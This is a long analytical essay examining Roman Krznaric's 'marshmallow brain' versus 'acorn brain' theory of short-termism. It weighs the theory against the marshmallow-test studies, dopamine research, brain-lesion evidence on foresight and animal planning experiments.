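# Roman Krznaric on the "marshmallow brain" and the "acorn brain"

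## What Krznaric claims about the two brains

Roman Krznaric is a public philosopher who writes popular books about how ideas can change societies. He was born in Sydney in 1970, according to the New Statesman's *Roman Krznaric Q&A* (2024). He has a doctorate in political science and is a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing. His book *The Good Ancestor* came out in July 2020 and takes its title from a question that Jonas Salk, who led the team behind the first successful polio vaccine, asked in 1977: "Are we being good ancestors?" Krznaric compares the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote with the nearly seven trillion who, by the estimate he uses, will be born over the next 50,000 years. He argues that the living treat the future as a dumping ground, as if nobody were going to live there. In the book's second chapter, "The Marshmallow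 and the Acorn", he uses evidence about the brain to argue that people are capable of doing better.

Krznaric summarises the argument in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He starts by saying that people cope more or less well with a flood, a pandemic or a war once it has arrived, but badly with problems that build up over decades, such as climate change or inherited inequality of wealth. Here he names AI and bioweapons among the technologies that people freely create and that could do devastating harm to their descendants. He mentions AI and bioweapons together again in a video for the website Big Think, *Retrain your brain for long-term thinking*. In a later book, *History for Tomorrow*, he looks to the origins of capitalism for ideas about controlling AI.

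### The marshmallow and the acorn

A time horizon is how far ahead a person or an institution looks when deciding what to do. It might be an hour or two when choosing lunch and decades when choosing a pension. Short-termism means giving near-term results too much weight relative to later ones. For most people "the future goes dark after 15 to 20 years", according to the writer Derek Sivers's notes on *The Good Ancestor*.

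Krznaric traces short-term thinking to a division in the brain. He calls one part the marshmallow brain, which he dates to about 80 million years ago and says focuses people on instant rewards. The name comes from a 1960s psychology experiment in which children who resisted eating a marshmallow for 15 minutes earned a second one. His examples are mostly digital. In an Irish Times interview with Joe Humphreys, *Your 'marshmallow brain' vs your 'acorn brain'*, Krznaric says the lure of immediate reward keeps people clicking the "buy now" button. In the essay, he adds the constant scrolling and swiping that social media companies encourage.

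The acorn brain is his name for the part of the brain that gives people "a rare ability to think, plan and strategize over long timeframes". He says it is only two million years old and sits in the frontal lobe, especially the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. He credits it with people's ability to save for their pensions and write song lists for their own funerals, and also with the Great Wall of China and voyages into space. The name comes from the image of someone planting an acorn for posterity, because the tree will mature long after the planter is dead.

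The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's outer layer, behind the forehead. It is involved in planning, controlling action and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is its upper outer part on each side of the head. Krznaric thus locates the acorn brain fairly precisely, but in the essay he gives no location for the marshmallow brain. The nearest match in neuroscience is the reward system, a set of connected regions that learn about rewards and motivate people to pursue them. Many of these regions use the chemical messenger dopamine. Krznaric hints at this system when he writes of social media giving users "dopamine hits", and Sivers's notes include a line about a "pleasure system" that goes wrong when short-term desires take it over.

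### The argument in four premises

Krznaric does not number his steps. Put together from the essay and the interviews, they run as follows:

1. An old part of the brain, about 80 million years old and shared with rats, pulls people towards instant reward.
2. A newer part, about two million years old and centred on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, gives humans a rare ability to plan far ahead.
3. The two parts struggle with each other. People use the older one more, and modern institutions strengthen it.
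4. Because the newer part belongs to human nature, people can learn to act for distant generations, and believing this about themselves helps them do so.

The mention of rats comes from an interview on the FUTURES Podcast, *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*. When asked why humans have such trouble with the future, Krznaric said his instinct was to think about the brain, which he had begun to do after talking to a friend, the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach. So he got the first premise at least partly from a specialist. In the essay, he gives no source for the figure of 80 million years.

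Krznaric supports the second premise by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee will strip the leaves off a branch to make a tool for poking into a termite hole, which is planning of a sort. But Krznaric writes that no chimpanzee will ever prepare twelve such sticks and store them for the following week. Humans prepare ahead like this all the time. He quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert, who calls the capacity to think long term "one of the brain's most stunning innovations". He places the acorn brain within a young field called prospective psychology, which studies prospection, the imagining and evaluating of possible futures. He draws on other scholars for four explanations of how the ability evolved, which involve navigation, grandmothers, cooperation and stone tools.

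Krznaric's third premise is that the two brains are in conflict. The opening part of his book is titled "The Tug of War for Time", and in the Big Think video he describes "a struggle going on between the marshmallow and the acorn". He illustrates it with small choices, such as whether to party today or save for a pension, and whether to upgrade to the latest iPhone or plant a seed. He also told Humphreys that social, economic and political institutions "exacerbate the powers of the marshmallow brain", whether through an app that delivers an instant thrill or an electoral cycle that makes the next vote seem more important than the next generation.

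The fourth premise contains two claims. The first is that the capacity exists and people can switch it on, and the second is that the story people tell about human nature changes how they behave. To support the second, Krznaric cites studies of economics students. Those who learned that human beings are essentially rational and self-interested were more likely to act selfishly at the end of their courses than first-year students were. He reasons by analogy that people who learn that they are born marshmallow snatchers will act that way, while those who learn about the acorn brain will plan. The analogy is suggestive, but the students' lessons concerned selfishness, and it is Krznaric who extends the finding to foresight.

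Krznaric also credits saving for a pension, choosing songs for one's own funeral and planting an acorn to the same part of the brain, although only planting the acorn benefits a stranger. Grouping them makes evidence that people can plan ahead seem like evidence that they are generous towards people not yet born. Someone could be very good at planning and still not care about future generations. Krznaric partly concedes this on the podcast, where he quotes a former head of Goldman Sachs describing the bank as "long-term greedy" and calls this too narrow a form of long-term thinking.

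### Two tensions in the account

Krznaric describes the two brains in literal terms. In the Long Now essay he calls it a "scientific truth" that humans are "wired for long-term thinking like almost no other animals", and says that to grasp this we need to understand the difference between the two brains. He gives their ages and a location. He went further when talking to the journalist Huw Morris, saying that many cultures have a story about growing trees that the planter will never see, "but it's part of our neuroanatomy". Some readers have taken him literally. The Cyprus Mail's *how to retrain your brain for long term thinking* (2021), a notice of the Big Think video, introduced "the two parts of the human brain that are driving our decisions".

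Others read the two brains as a metaphor. Morris wrote of two kinds of *thinking*, short-term and long-term, and didn't define them by anatomy. At least one reviewer of the book calls the marshmallow and the acorn a metaphor. Krznaric's presentation encourages this reading. According to Sivers's notes, he asks readers of the book to picture a squishy pink marshmallow in the left hand and a shiny green acorn in the right. He also thinks highly of metaphor in general. On the podcast Two Pages with MBS, he said that geological tables did nothing for him, and that he only began to feel the depth of time through the image of a nail file wiping out human history in one stroke. He was not talking about the two brains there, but his view of metaphor gives him good reason to use a vivid picture of the mind. Such a picture can be useful without being true of any organ, whereas a claim that a structure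 in the frontal lobe appeared two million years ago has to be judged on whether it is true.

The other tension concerns which brain is dominant. In the essay, Krznaric calls humans long-term planners "extraordinaire", yet on the FUTURES Podcast he said the short-term brain is "more dominant". Both can be true, since the first claim compares humans with other animals and the second compares two tendencies within one person. A species could be the best planner on Earth and still plan rarely. Krznaric takes roughly this line in the essay when he reports Gilbert's view that the skill is recent and that people are not very good at using it, ducking a baseball thrown at their head far more readily than they deal with climate change.

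Krznaric doesn't make clear why the marshmallow brain dominates. On the podcast he mentions its dominance right after saying that the acorn brain is only a couple of million years old, which makes it sound as though the older brain is stronger because of its age. He told Humphreys instead that people are "much more accustomed to using" their short-term brains, which makes the dominance sound like a habit. His whole programme relies on changing habits through practice and better surroundings, and an advantage fixed by evolution would be much harder to change.

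### Causes outside the brain

Krznaric said on the FUTURES Podcast that the brain is "part of the answer, but not the whole answer by any means", and then discussed clocks. The first mechanical clocks, in the fourteenth century, chimed perhaps once an hour or once every quarter of an hour. Clocks had minute hands by 1700 and second hands by 1800, and algorithms now trade shares in nanoseconds. Merchants needed to measure time, and factory owners needed to time their workers. He also points to Christianity, which he says replaced a cyclical view of time with a line running from the creation to the end of the world.

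Humphreys lists six drivers of short-termism from the book: the tyranny of the clock, digital distraction, political presentism, speculative capitalism, global uncertainty and a fixation on economic growth. Political presentism is Krznaric's term for politics confined to the present moment. Its causes, as he described them to Humphreys, include the next election, round-the-clock news, and corporate funders who care more about their own near-term interests than about society's future. Investors who want quick gains also make it hard for managers to take the long view, even at companies with fine mission statements. Krznaric also objects to how governments discount future benefits when they appraise big projects, giving less weight to people's welfare the further in the future those people live. He says that in practice anything more than 50 years away barely counts.

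These causes may explain more than the two brains do. A part of the brain that is 80 million years old cannot by itself explain a quickening that began in the fourteenth century, or differences between peoples with the same anatomy. Krznaric himself points to the Haudenosaunee of North America, who weigh decisions by their effects many generations ahead, and to the Māori idea of *whakapapa*, a chain of life that runs from the distant past into the distant future. If horizons vary that much between cultures, then biology makes both short and long horizons possible, and culture does much to determine which one people adopt.

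### Exercises, buttons and robes

The Experiment, the American publisher of *The Good Ancestor*, advertises "six practical ways we can retrain our brains" in its blurb. Morris lists them as deep-time humility (seeing a human life against cosmic history), a legacy mindset, intergenerational justice, cathedral thinking, holistic forecasting and a transcendent goal. Cathedral thinking means planning projects that may outlast the planner, and Krznaric calls it perhaps "the clearest practical expression of our acorn brains". Retraining here seems to mean something like forming a habit. On Two Pages with MBS, Krznaric suggested asking oneself every morning, "how can I be a good ancestor today?"

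Krznaric's best-known exercise began at a workshop on a hillside in south-west England. Participants closed their eyes and pictured a young person they cared about; Krznaric chose his daughter, then aged ten. They took a step forward and imagined that person 30 years later. They took another step and imagined the person's 90th birthday party, with family and friends gathered, and looked out of the window at the world outside. The 90-year-old was about to give a speech, saw a photograph of the participant on the mantelpiece, and decided to tell the guests what this dead ancestor had left behind. Each participant then wrote down the speech. Krznaric says the exercise made his hair stand on end, and that he realised his daughter could easily be alive in 2100. In a shorter version in the Big Think video, someone places a newborn great-grandchild in the 90-year-old's arms. He presents the exercise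 as a prompt to the imagination and cites no test of whether people act differently afterwards.

Krznaric does give figures for the legacy mindset. He told Morris that about 6% of people in the UK leave money to charity in their wills. Asking people to do so raises the share to 12%, he said, and asking whether they feel passionate about a cause raises it to 17%. But he acknowledged that "these nudges aren't how we transform societies or economies".

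Krznaric imagines an online shop that replaces its "buy now" button with a "buy later" button. A dropdown menu lets shoppers choose to buy now, in a week, in a month or in a year, or to borrow from a friend. If they choose a year, the shop emails them a year later to ask whether they still want the item. The button puts a delay between impulse and purchase by changing the shopper's surroundings, not their character. The idea makes sense without any theory of the brain, but the shop would have to be willing to lose the sale.

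Krznaric's favourite civic example is Future Design, a Japanese movement that invites residents to draw up plans for their towns. Half of them take part as themselves, while the other half put on ceremonial robes and imagine that they live in 2060. Krznaric reports that the second group systematically proposes far more ambitious plans, from long-term investment in healthcare to action on climate change. The method has spread to Kyoto and to Japan's finance ministry. His evidence concerns the plans people propose and doesn't show what towns then fund and build.

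## The marshmallow brain and the evidence on immediate rewards

Krznaric bases his case for the marshmallow brain on the nursery-school experiment it is named after and on his claim that humans share this part of the brain with rats. Psychologists have repeated and debated the experiment for half a century, so it is much easier to check than the claim about rats.

### The Stanford experiments

Walter Mischel became a psychology professor at Stanford University in 1962. In *The Marshmallow Test*, he recalls watching his three small daughters grow within a few years from screaming babies into children who could sit more or less still and wait for something they wanted. He had no idea how they did it. Stanford had just built the Bing Nursery School, which had small research rooms with one-way glass, and he and his students spent months there devising a game that would put a child in real conflict.

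In one version of the test, described in *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*, Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss (1972) tested 50 children aged between three and a half and five and a half. The experimenter taught each child that ringing a desk bell would bring the experimenter back immediately, then lifted a cake tin to reveal a marshmallow and a stick pretzel and asked which the child would rather eat. Children who waited for the experimenter to return unprompted could have their favourite, while those who rang the bell got the other one. In other versions, the choice was between one marshmallow and two. The experimenter did not say how long the wait would be, and Mischel found that telling the children made no difference because they were too young to distinguish five minutes from fifteen.

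Thirty of the children waited with both treats in front of them. Ten had nothing else to do and lasted less than half a minute on average. Another ten had a Slinky, a toy spring, and averaged 8.59 minutes. The last ten had no toy, but the experimenter had invited them to think about anything fun, and they averaged 12.12 minutes. The other 20 children had the toy or the fun thoughts but no treat to wait for. They called the experimenter back much sooner than the children who had both a distraction and a treat to wait for, so the distractions alone did not keep children in the room.

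In a second experiment, children who thought sad thoughts or thought about the treats gave up early. In a third, the treats were out of sight, but thinking about them still shortened the wait.

An earlier result is harder to explain as a contest between immediate and delayed rewards. Mischel and Ebbesen (1970), in *Attention in delay of gratification*, had 32 children wait with different treats in view. The children waited longest when they could see neither treat, although the researchers had expected that seeing the better, delayed treat would help them hold out for it. Seeing only that treat cut the wait about as much as seeing only the immediate one. The researchers concluded that waiting is frustrating, and that anything that reminds children of what they can't yet have makes it worse. Many of the children seemed to know this, and covered their eyes, talked to themselves or stared at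 the mirror.

### Did the majority fail?

Krznaric writes in *How Humans Grew Acorn Brains*, his Long Now Foundation essay, that "the majority failed" the test. On the FUTURES Podcast he said that the majority "snatched the marshmallow". "Snatched" is inaccurate, at least for the 1972 study, where children who failed usually rang a bell and settled for the lesser treat. One child ate the food while the experimenter was out, and the researchers excluded that child from the results.

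The best figures for checking the claim come from Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990), *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies From Preschool Delay of Gratification*. Between 1968 and 1974, 653 children took part in the Bing experiments, usually with a 15-minute limit, and the paper gives waiting times for 185 of them. Fifty-two of these children had the treats in view and no advice on what to think about. They waited 365 seconds on average, with any wait over 15 minutes counted as 15 minutes. If more than 41% had lasted that long, their times alone would have pushed the average above 365 seconds. So at least 59% gave up early, and Krznaric is right about this version of the test.

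Krznaric may not be right about other versions of the experiment. When the researchers covered the treats, 58 children waited an average of 590 seconds, which could mean that most of them succeeded or that most failed. In a later American study with visible treats but a limit of seven minutes, 56% of the children waited to the end. A visible treat clearly is a strong temptation for a bored four-year-old, but how often children give in depends on the length of the wait and what else there is to look at or think about.

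### Hot and cool systems

Mischel explained these results with two "closely interacting systems" in the brain. The hot system is emotional, reflexive and unconscious, and the cool system is reflective, slower and effortful. The American Psychological Association's guide *What You Need to Know about Willpower* likens them to the devil and the angel on a cartoon character's shoulders. A child who dwells on how chewy the marshmallow is finds it more tempting, while one who imagines it as a framed picture finds it less tempting and can wait longer.

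Mischel's distinction between a "hot brain" and a "cool brain" looks like the forerunner of Krznaric's pair. According to Resilience's *Hot Brain Cool Brain*, Mischel used those terms in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, where Krznaric is a research fellow. Krznaric probably drew on the distinction, but this isn't certain because his essay mentions the marshmallow test and not the two systems.

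The two pairs don't quite match, though, because Mischel's systems differ in how a person responds to a temptation, while Krznaric's differ in how far ahead a person looks. The children who did best in 1972 were thinking about songs and toys, not the future, and those who concentrated on the reward to come did badly. The cool system helped children wait by taking their minds off the future reward, which is nearly the reverse of what the acorn brain is supposed to do. Mischel's view that waiting is "an acquirable cognitive skill" may fit Krznaric's programme better, because that programme depends on people being able to learn foresight.

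### What waiting predicts

The experiments became famous for what happened to the children later. By 1984 Mischel's team had answers from the parents of 185 children, including 94 scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Shoda and colleagues found that children who had waited longer tended to do better academically and to cope better with frustration and stress. As they expected, the pattern appeared among children who had faced visible treats without any advice. Mischel later reported that the longer waiters also had a lower body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, at around age 30. But the groups were small and consisted mostly of middle-class children of Stanford's staff and students.

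In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018), Watts, Duncan and Quan analysed data on 918 children, concentrating on those whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This association was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by another two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Most of the remaining association came from whether a child could wait 20 seconds. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts said that teaching a child to delay gratification without changing the child's broader abilities would probably have very small effects later on.

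The adult results are weaker still. In *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes*, Jessica Sperber and three colleagues (2024) followed 702 children from the same American project, who were tested at four and a half and surveyed at 26. Longer waits went with more education and a lower body mass index, but each correlation was only 0.17 in size, so waiting time accounted for about 3% of the differences between people. The link with education disappeared after the researchers adjusted for demographics, and the link with body mass index disappeared after they also adjusted for early background and the home. Waiting time did not predict debt, depression, drug use or contact with the police. Oddly, children who waited between two and seven minutes earned less as adults than those who gave up within 20 seconds. The researchers attributed this partly to an unusually high number of people in that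 group with no earnings.

A team that included Mischel also followed the original Bing children into their forties. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that the quick eaters were generally no worse off in money, education or health than the patient ones. Sperber and her colleagues warn against relying on this result because the group's average net worth was $1.8 million.

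Self-control still matters, but a single test with one treat is a poor way to measure it. Sperber and her colleagues cite a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which broad ratings of children's self-control predicted their health, wealth and criminal records as adults, even after allowing for IQ and family background. Other researchers have since found the same in Britain and the United States.

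Krznaric does not repeat the claims about later success, and his premise does not depend on them. Everyone might feel a pull towards immediate reward even if differences between children on the test did not predict their futures. But much of the test's authority comes from the belief that a child's behaviour during a few minutes alone with a marshmallow reveals something deep and lasting, and the larger studies give little support for that belief.

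### When eating the treat makes sense

The psychologist Celeste Kidd came to doubt the usual reading of the test while working at an emergency shelter for families. On Hidden Brain's *When to Eat the Marshmallow*, she describes a preschooler called Jojo who was about to put a lollipop in her mouth when another child ran up and took it. Jojo didn't cry and walked on as if nothing had happened. Kidd at first wondered whether something was wrong with her. Then she realised that children at the shelter took things from each other all the time, and that Jojo had not expected to keep the lollipop for long. Kidd also saw children break donated toys as soon as they got them. Each family had only one storage basket, the size of a shoebox, which was too small for a big doll.

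Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested the idea in an experiment published in 2013. An adult first promised each child better materials. She came back with them for some children and told the others that she didn't have any after all. Then the children took the marshmallow test. According to Scientific American's *To Predict Success in Children, Look Beyond Willpower*, the children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average and the others waited three.

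Giving up can be sensible. Suppose a child thinks there is a probability *p* that the adult will bring two marshmallows, and finds waiting as unpleasant as losing *c* marshmallows. Waiting is worth 2*p* − *c*, and eating now is worth 1. If *p* is below one half, waiting is worth less than eating now, even for a child who doesn't mind waiting. The broken promise in Kidd's experiment lowered *p*. And because the children didn't know how long the wait would be, any of them might reasonably have grown less sure of the second marshmallow as the minutes passed.

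Mischel's distractions affected *c* instead. He and his colleagues randomly assigned children to the toy, the fun thoughts or no distraction, and made them all the same promise, so differences in trust can't explain why some lasted half a minute and others 12 minutes. Temptation can therefore still shorten a child's wait, but Kidd's experiment shows that an observer can't tell from the waiting time whether a child gave in to temptation or expected the promise to be broken.

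Krznaric acknowledges this problem in the essay, granting that children from wealthier families find it easier to resist and that "a lack of trust and fear of scarcity" can push a child towards eating the treat. He then turns to "a more fundamental critique", which is that people also have an acorn brain. He deserves credit for raising the point about trust and scarcity, but it weakens his argument more than he allows. A child who eats the marshmallow because adults break promises has looked ahead and judged what is likely to happen, which is the kind of thinking Krznaric assigns to the acorn brain. Some of the children he counts as failures may therefore have been using the ability he says they failed to use. The concession does fit his argument about institutions, since people who can't rely on the future have good reason to discount it.

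### Rats, dopamine and wanting

Krznaric's friend Morten Kringelbach, who set him thinking about the brain, studies pleasure and directs the Oxford centre where Krznaric is a fellow. In a lecture posted by the University of Oxford, Kringelbach describes pleasure cycles as "largely built for survival". Researchers throughout the field are interested in what humans and other animals have in common, and much of what they know about reward comes from rats. Anthes (2024) recounts that rats will repeatedly press a lever for food, drugs or a small electric shock to the brain's "pleasure center".

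The figure of 80 million years may come from the same comparison, since it is close to common estimates of when the ancestors of rats and humans split. But that date would only give a minimum age, because anything both species inherited must have existed before the split. Peter Kareiva, an environmental scientist, makes a very similar argument in UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability's *Beyond tomorrow*, but he blames a "lizard brain", which would have to be far older. Neither Krznaric's argument nor Kareiva's depends much on the date.

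Rats are also less simple than the story suggests, because they will sometimes wait for a larger reward. In experiments such as one described in eLife's *The wisdom of aging?*, researchers offer them a small amount of food now or a larger amount after a delay.

"Instant gratification" also covers two things that neuroscientists separate. Wanting is the motivation to go after a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Kent Berridge, who has often written with Kringelbach, studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their reward systems. They did not want food enough to go and get it, and would have starved if nobody had fed them, yet they still licked their lips at a sweet taste, a sign that they liked it. Dopamine seems to matter much more for wanting than for liking, and the neurologist Paul Goldsmith, writing in Science in Parliament (2025), calls it the fuel of goal pursuit.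 When Krznaric writes of "dopamine hits" from social media, he probably means pleasure, but wanting fits his example better, since people can keep scrolling long after they have stopped enjoying it.

Dopamine also has a lot to do with the future. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Neuroscientists usually describe this signal as a prediction error:

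δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V*(now) is the total future reward the animal expected a moment ago, and *V*(next) is the total it expects from here on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is close to 0, only the next moment matters, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards matter almost as much as near ones. A positive δ means that things are going better than expected.

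On this account, the signal responds to news about the future as well as to rewards in the present. It can keep someone working towards a degree as well as drive them to check a phone. Krznaric has good grounds for saying that people share an old reward system with rats and that companies can exploit it, but the system is not limited to immediate rewards.

### From fifteen minutes to a century

A century is about three and a half million times as long as the wait in the marshmallow test. The children in Mischel's experiments were also waiting for treats for themselves, so the experiments did not test whether a patient child would leave a marshmallow for the next child.

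The children also found out whether the adult came back, and either way they learned something about waiting and about that adult. People who plant an oak or cut carbon emissions for the sake of the next century will die before they learn the outcome.

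## The acorn brain and the evidence on planning ahead

To plant an oak for the next century, people need the ability to imagine a world they will not live to see and some reason to care about the people in it. Krznaric's second premise is about the ability, which he locates mainly in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

### Prospection

Krznaric cites the psychologist Martin Seligman, who thinks his field has spent too long explaining behaviour by the past. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* (2013), Seligman, Railton and colleagues argue that prospection is central to how people think and act. At its simplest, prospection involves a person or animal coming up with thoughts of the form "if X, then Y" and evaluating them. For example, someone might think, "If I ring my friend now, I'll wake her, and if I wait until noon, she'll be at work." They use memory to predict these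 outcomes, but they choose by comparing them.

Some of their evidence comes from rats. In 1929 Karl Lashley described rats that had learned to turn left in a T-shaped maze to reach food. He then damaged the part of the brain they needed for turning left. If the rats had learned only a movement, they should have got stuck at the junction. Instead they turned 270 degrees to the right to reach the food, some of them rolling or dragging paralysed limbs, so they seemed to know where they were going.

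Seligman and his co-authors credit "intelligent animals" with some prospection, but he distinguishes humans from other animals more sharply in *We aren't built to live in the moment*, a Gulf News essay he wrote with the journalist John Tierney. He says foresight best distinguishes humans, proposes renaming the species *Homo prospectus*, and claims that hardly any other creature can think more than a few minutes ahead. Even booking a restaurant table for Saturday requires two people to imagine the same evening and trust each other to turn up. The essay also describes a study that contacted nearly 500 adults in Chicago during the day to ask what they were thinking about. They thought about the future three times as often as the past. This is good evidence that people often think ahead, but it doesn't show that they think far ahead, since wondering what to cook tonight also counts.

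Dan Gilbert, Krznaric's other main authority, is more doubtful about how well people use the ability. The phrase Krznaric quotes about one of the brain's "most stunning innovations" appears in a Los Angeles Times article that Gilbert reprinted on his blog, in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). Gilbert was praising the ability to "duck that which is not yet coming", with dental floss and American retirement accounts as his examples, but he considers it unfinished, "still in beta testing". Krznaric extends this praise to long-term thinking in general.

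Gilbert also gives four reasons why global warming fails to alarm people: no human enemy is behind it, it doesn't offend anyone's moral sense, it happens too gradually to notice, and it threatens the future. If he is right, a longer time horizon would remove only the last of these obstacles. His newspaper article reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much each one matters.

### Where the brain imagines the future

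Researchers can learn what a brain region does by studying what people lose when it is damaged. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Dissociable elements of human foresight*, came close to testing Krznaric's choice of region directly. They asked 64 people to name five events that might happen in the rest of their lives and estimate how far off each was. Some of these people had damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and others had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is lower down and nearer the midline.

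| Group | People | Most distant event, average years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 26 | 13.0 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 13 | 10.0 |
| Dorsolateral damage | 13 | 9.4 |
| Ventromedial damage | 12 | 5.6 |

Brain injury of any kind may shorten how far ahead a person looks, so the fairest comparison is with patients whose brain injuries spared the frontal lobes. Patients with dorsolateral damage looked about as far ahead as this group, while those with ventromedial damage looked only a little over half as far. If long-term thinking depended mainly on the dorsolateral cortex, one would expect the patients with dorsolateral damage to have the shorter horizon.

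The groups were small, though, and the difference between the two frontal groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Each dorsolateral patient also had damage on only one side of the brain, so the other side may have compensated.

Fellows and Farah also found that people with shorter horizons tended to be more apathetic but no more impulsive. They had apathy scores for only 24 people and call the result preliminary. Still, it suggests that someone may fail to look ahead because they lack motivation, even if they feel no strong pull towards instant reward.

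Later research gives the dorsolateral cortex a larger role. Ciaramelli, Anelli and Frassinetti (2020), in *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage*, describe a "core network" that people use both to remember the past and to imagine the future, which includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the inner parts of the temporal lobes, and regions towards the back of the brain. But imagining the future engages the dorsolateral cortex more than remembering does, probably because people have to assemble a future event from many memories and from general knowledge. Damage or disruption to the lateral (outer) prefrontal cortex has also impaired people's thinking about the future while sparing their memory of the past. This is the best evidence for where Krznaric places the acorn brain.

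In their own experiment, Ciaramelli and her colleagues asked people to imagine themselves ten years in the past, in the present or ten years in the future. The participants then heard a series of events, such as the birth of a first child, and judged whether each had happened by that time. Seven patients with ventromedial damage had particular trouble imagining themselves in the future. Other studies of such patients had different results. One found more trouble with the past, and another found no trouble with either.

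The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for memory, also matters for planning ahead. Surgeons removed it, along with nearby tissue, from a patient known as H.M., who afterwards formed almost no new memories of events. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

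In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and ten similar people without such damage, to imagine ten scenes and describe them aloud. Seven were ordinary settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three were possible future events, such as something that might happen the next weekend. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the others 45.1. The patients did equally badly on the ordinary and the future scenes.

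Their main difficulty was with space. They mentioned fewer than half as many spatial details, and tended to describe separate images that didn't join up into a scene. The researchers gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells in case he couldn't think of what belongs on a beach, but he did no better.

One of the five, P01, had no trouble with the task. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) described a second such patient, Jon, in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*. Both men had severe amnesia and had lost half the volume of their hippocampi, but they could still imagine future scenes. Brain scans showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may have been enough for the task, so these cases don't rule out a need for the hippocampus.

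Planning also involves remembering to carry out the plan. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* reviews evidence that people with damage at the very front of the prefrontal cortex have difficulty with this. Researchers think this area is unusually large in humans, even relative to the size of the human brain, which makes it at least as good a candidate as the dorsolateral cortex for a distinctively human kind of planning. Krznaric is right that the frontal lobes are important for foresight, but foresight depends on more than one part of them, and much of it happens in other areas of the brain.

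All this evidence also concerns a fairly near future. *Subjective Time in Dementia* notes that most studies of people with dementia have asked about events a year ahead. Krznaric is interested in centuries, and in the future of societies more than of individuals. *Neural Substrates of Semantic Prospection* does look beyond personal life. It found that people with Alzheimer's disease or a form of frontotemporal dementia also struggled to think about the wider world's future, and linked this to a spread of prefrontal and temporal regions. But nobody has shown which parts of the brain people use to plan a project as long as building a cathedral, and Torrent and Turner write in *FutureMind* that the ability to imagine large and distant futures remains "mostly unstudied in Cognitive Science".

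### Do other animals plan?

To show that human foresight is unique, Krznaric says that a chimpanzee never sets a dozen termite sticks aside for next week. The best-known apparent counterexample is a male chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo who stockpiled stones to throw at visitors. Mathias Osvath, who reported the behaviour in 2009, said he collected them calmly in the morning, before visitors had arrived. Seligman and Tierney mention the chimpanzee but count this as short-term foresight and "nothing like *Homo prospectus*". A sceptic can add that he was one animal, and that he may have learned from experience that having stones nearby is useful.

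Experiments can control for more of this. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, carried it away and brought it back up to 14 hours later to get food. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Osvath reported similar results with ravens, over delays of up to 17 hours. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that the ravens had already learned to connect the tool with food, so a bird might choose the tool because it had become attractive, without imagining using it later.

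Many animals prepare for the future without thinking about it. A hibernating mammal has never been awake in winter, so it is very unlikely to be anticipating one. To show foresight, an animal should act for a need it doesn't have at the time. *Imagining the future* (Thom, Clayton and Simons, 2013) describes an experiment on western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it. The researchers made the birds want one food, such as pine nuts, when they were hiding it in the morning, and another, such as dog biscuits, when they recovered it in the afternoon. The birds hid the food they wanted at the time on the first morning, but on the second morning they hid the food they would want that afternoon.

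Clayton and her co-authors think the jays anticipated their afternoon appetite. The birds switched after only one afternoon's experience, which is quick for a habit, and Eurasian jays have since done something similar. But a jay could still learn from one afternoon, and the result can't show whether it pictures the afternoon ahead or simply comes to favour the food that turned out well.

None of these animals put tools away for a week, so Krznaric's example still holds. But the experiments make the contrast less stark than he suggests, because some animals can prepare for the next day, and one of the strongest cases is a bird that lacks a mammal's layered prefrontal cortex. Humans also don't always do better. People who shop while hungry buy too many biscuits and crisps, which is roughly the mistake the jays learned to avoid. In one comparison, humans were no more willing than chimpanzees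 to wait two minutes for a larger reward, although humans can obviously imagine two minutes ahead.

### Four explanations of how foresight evolved

In his Long Now Foundation essay, Krznaric takes the first of his four explanations, wayfinding, from the ecologist Thomas Princen. Early humans who hunted and foraged needed mental maps, and Princen argues that they had to map time as well as place, for instance by working out how long it would take to get from the stream to the forest and home again. The evidence from patients whose imagined scenes lacked spatial coherence gives this idea some support, since it suggests that the brain uses a sense of place to imagine a possible future. But that evidence points to the hippocampus, and rats seem to have mental maps too. Some of Lashley's rats escaped from the starting box and ran diagonally across the top of the maze to the food. Navigation may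 explain how foresight began in many animals, but it doesn't explain why humans have so much more of it.

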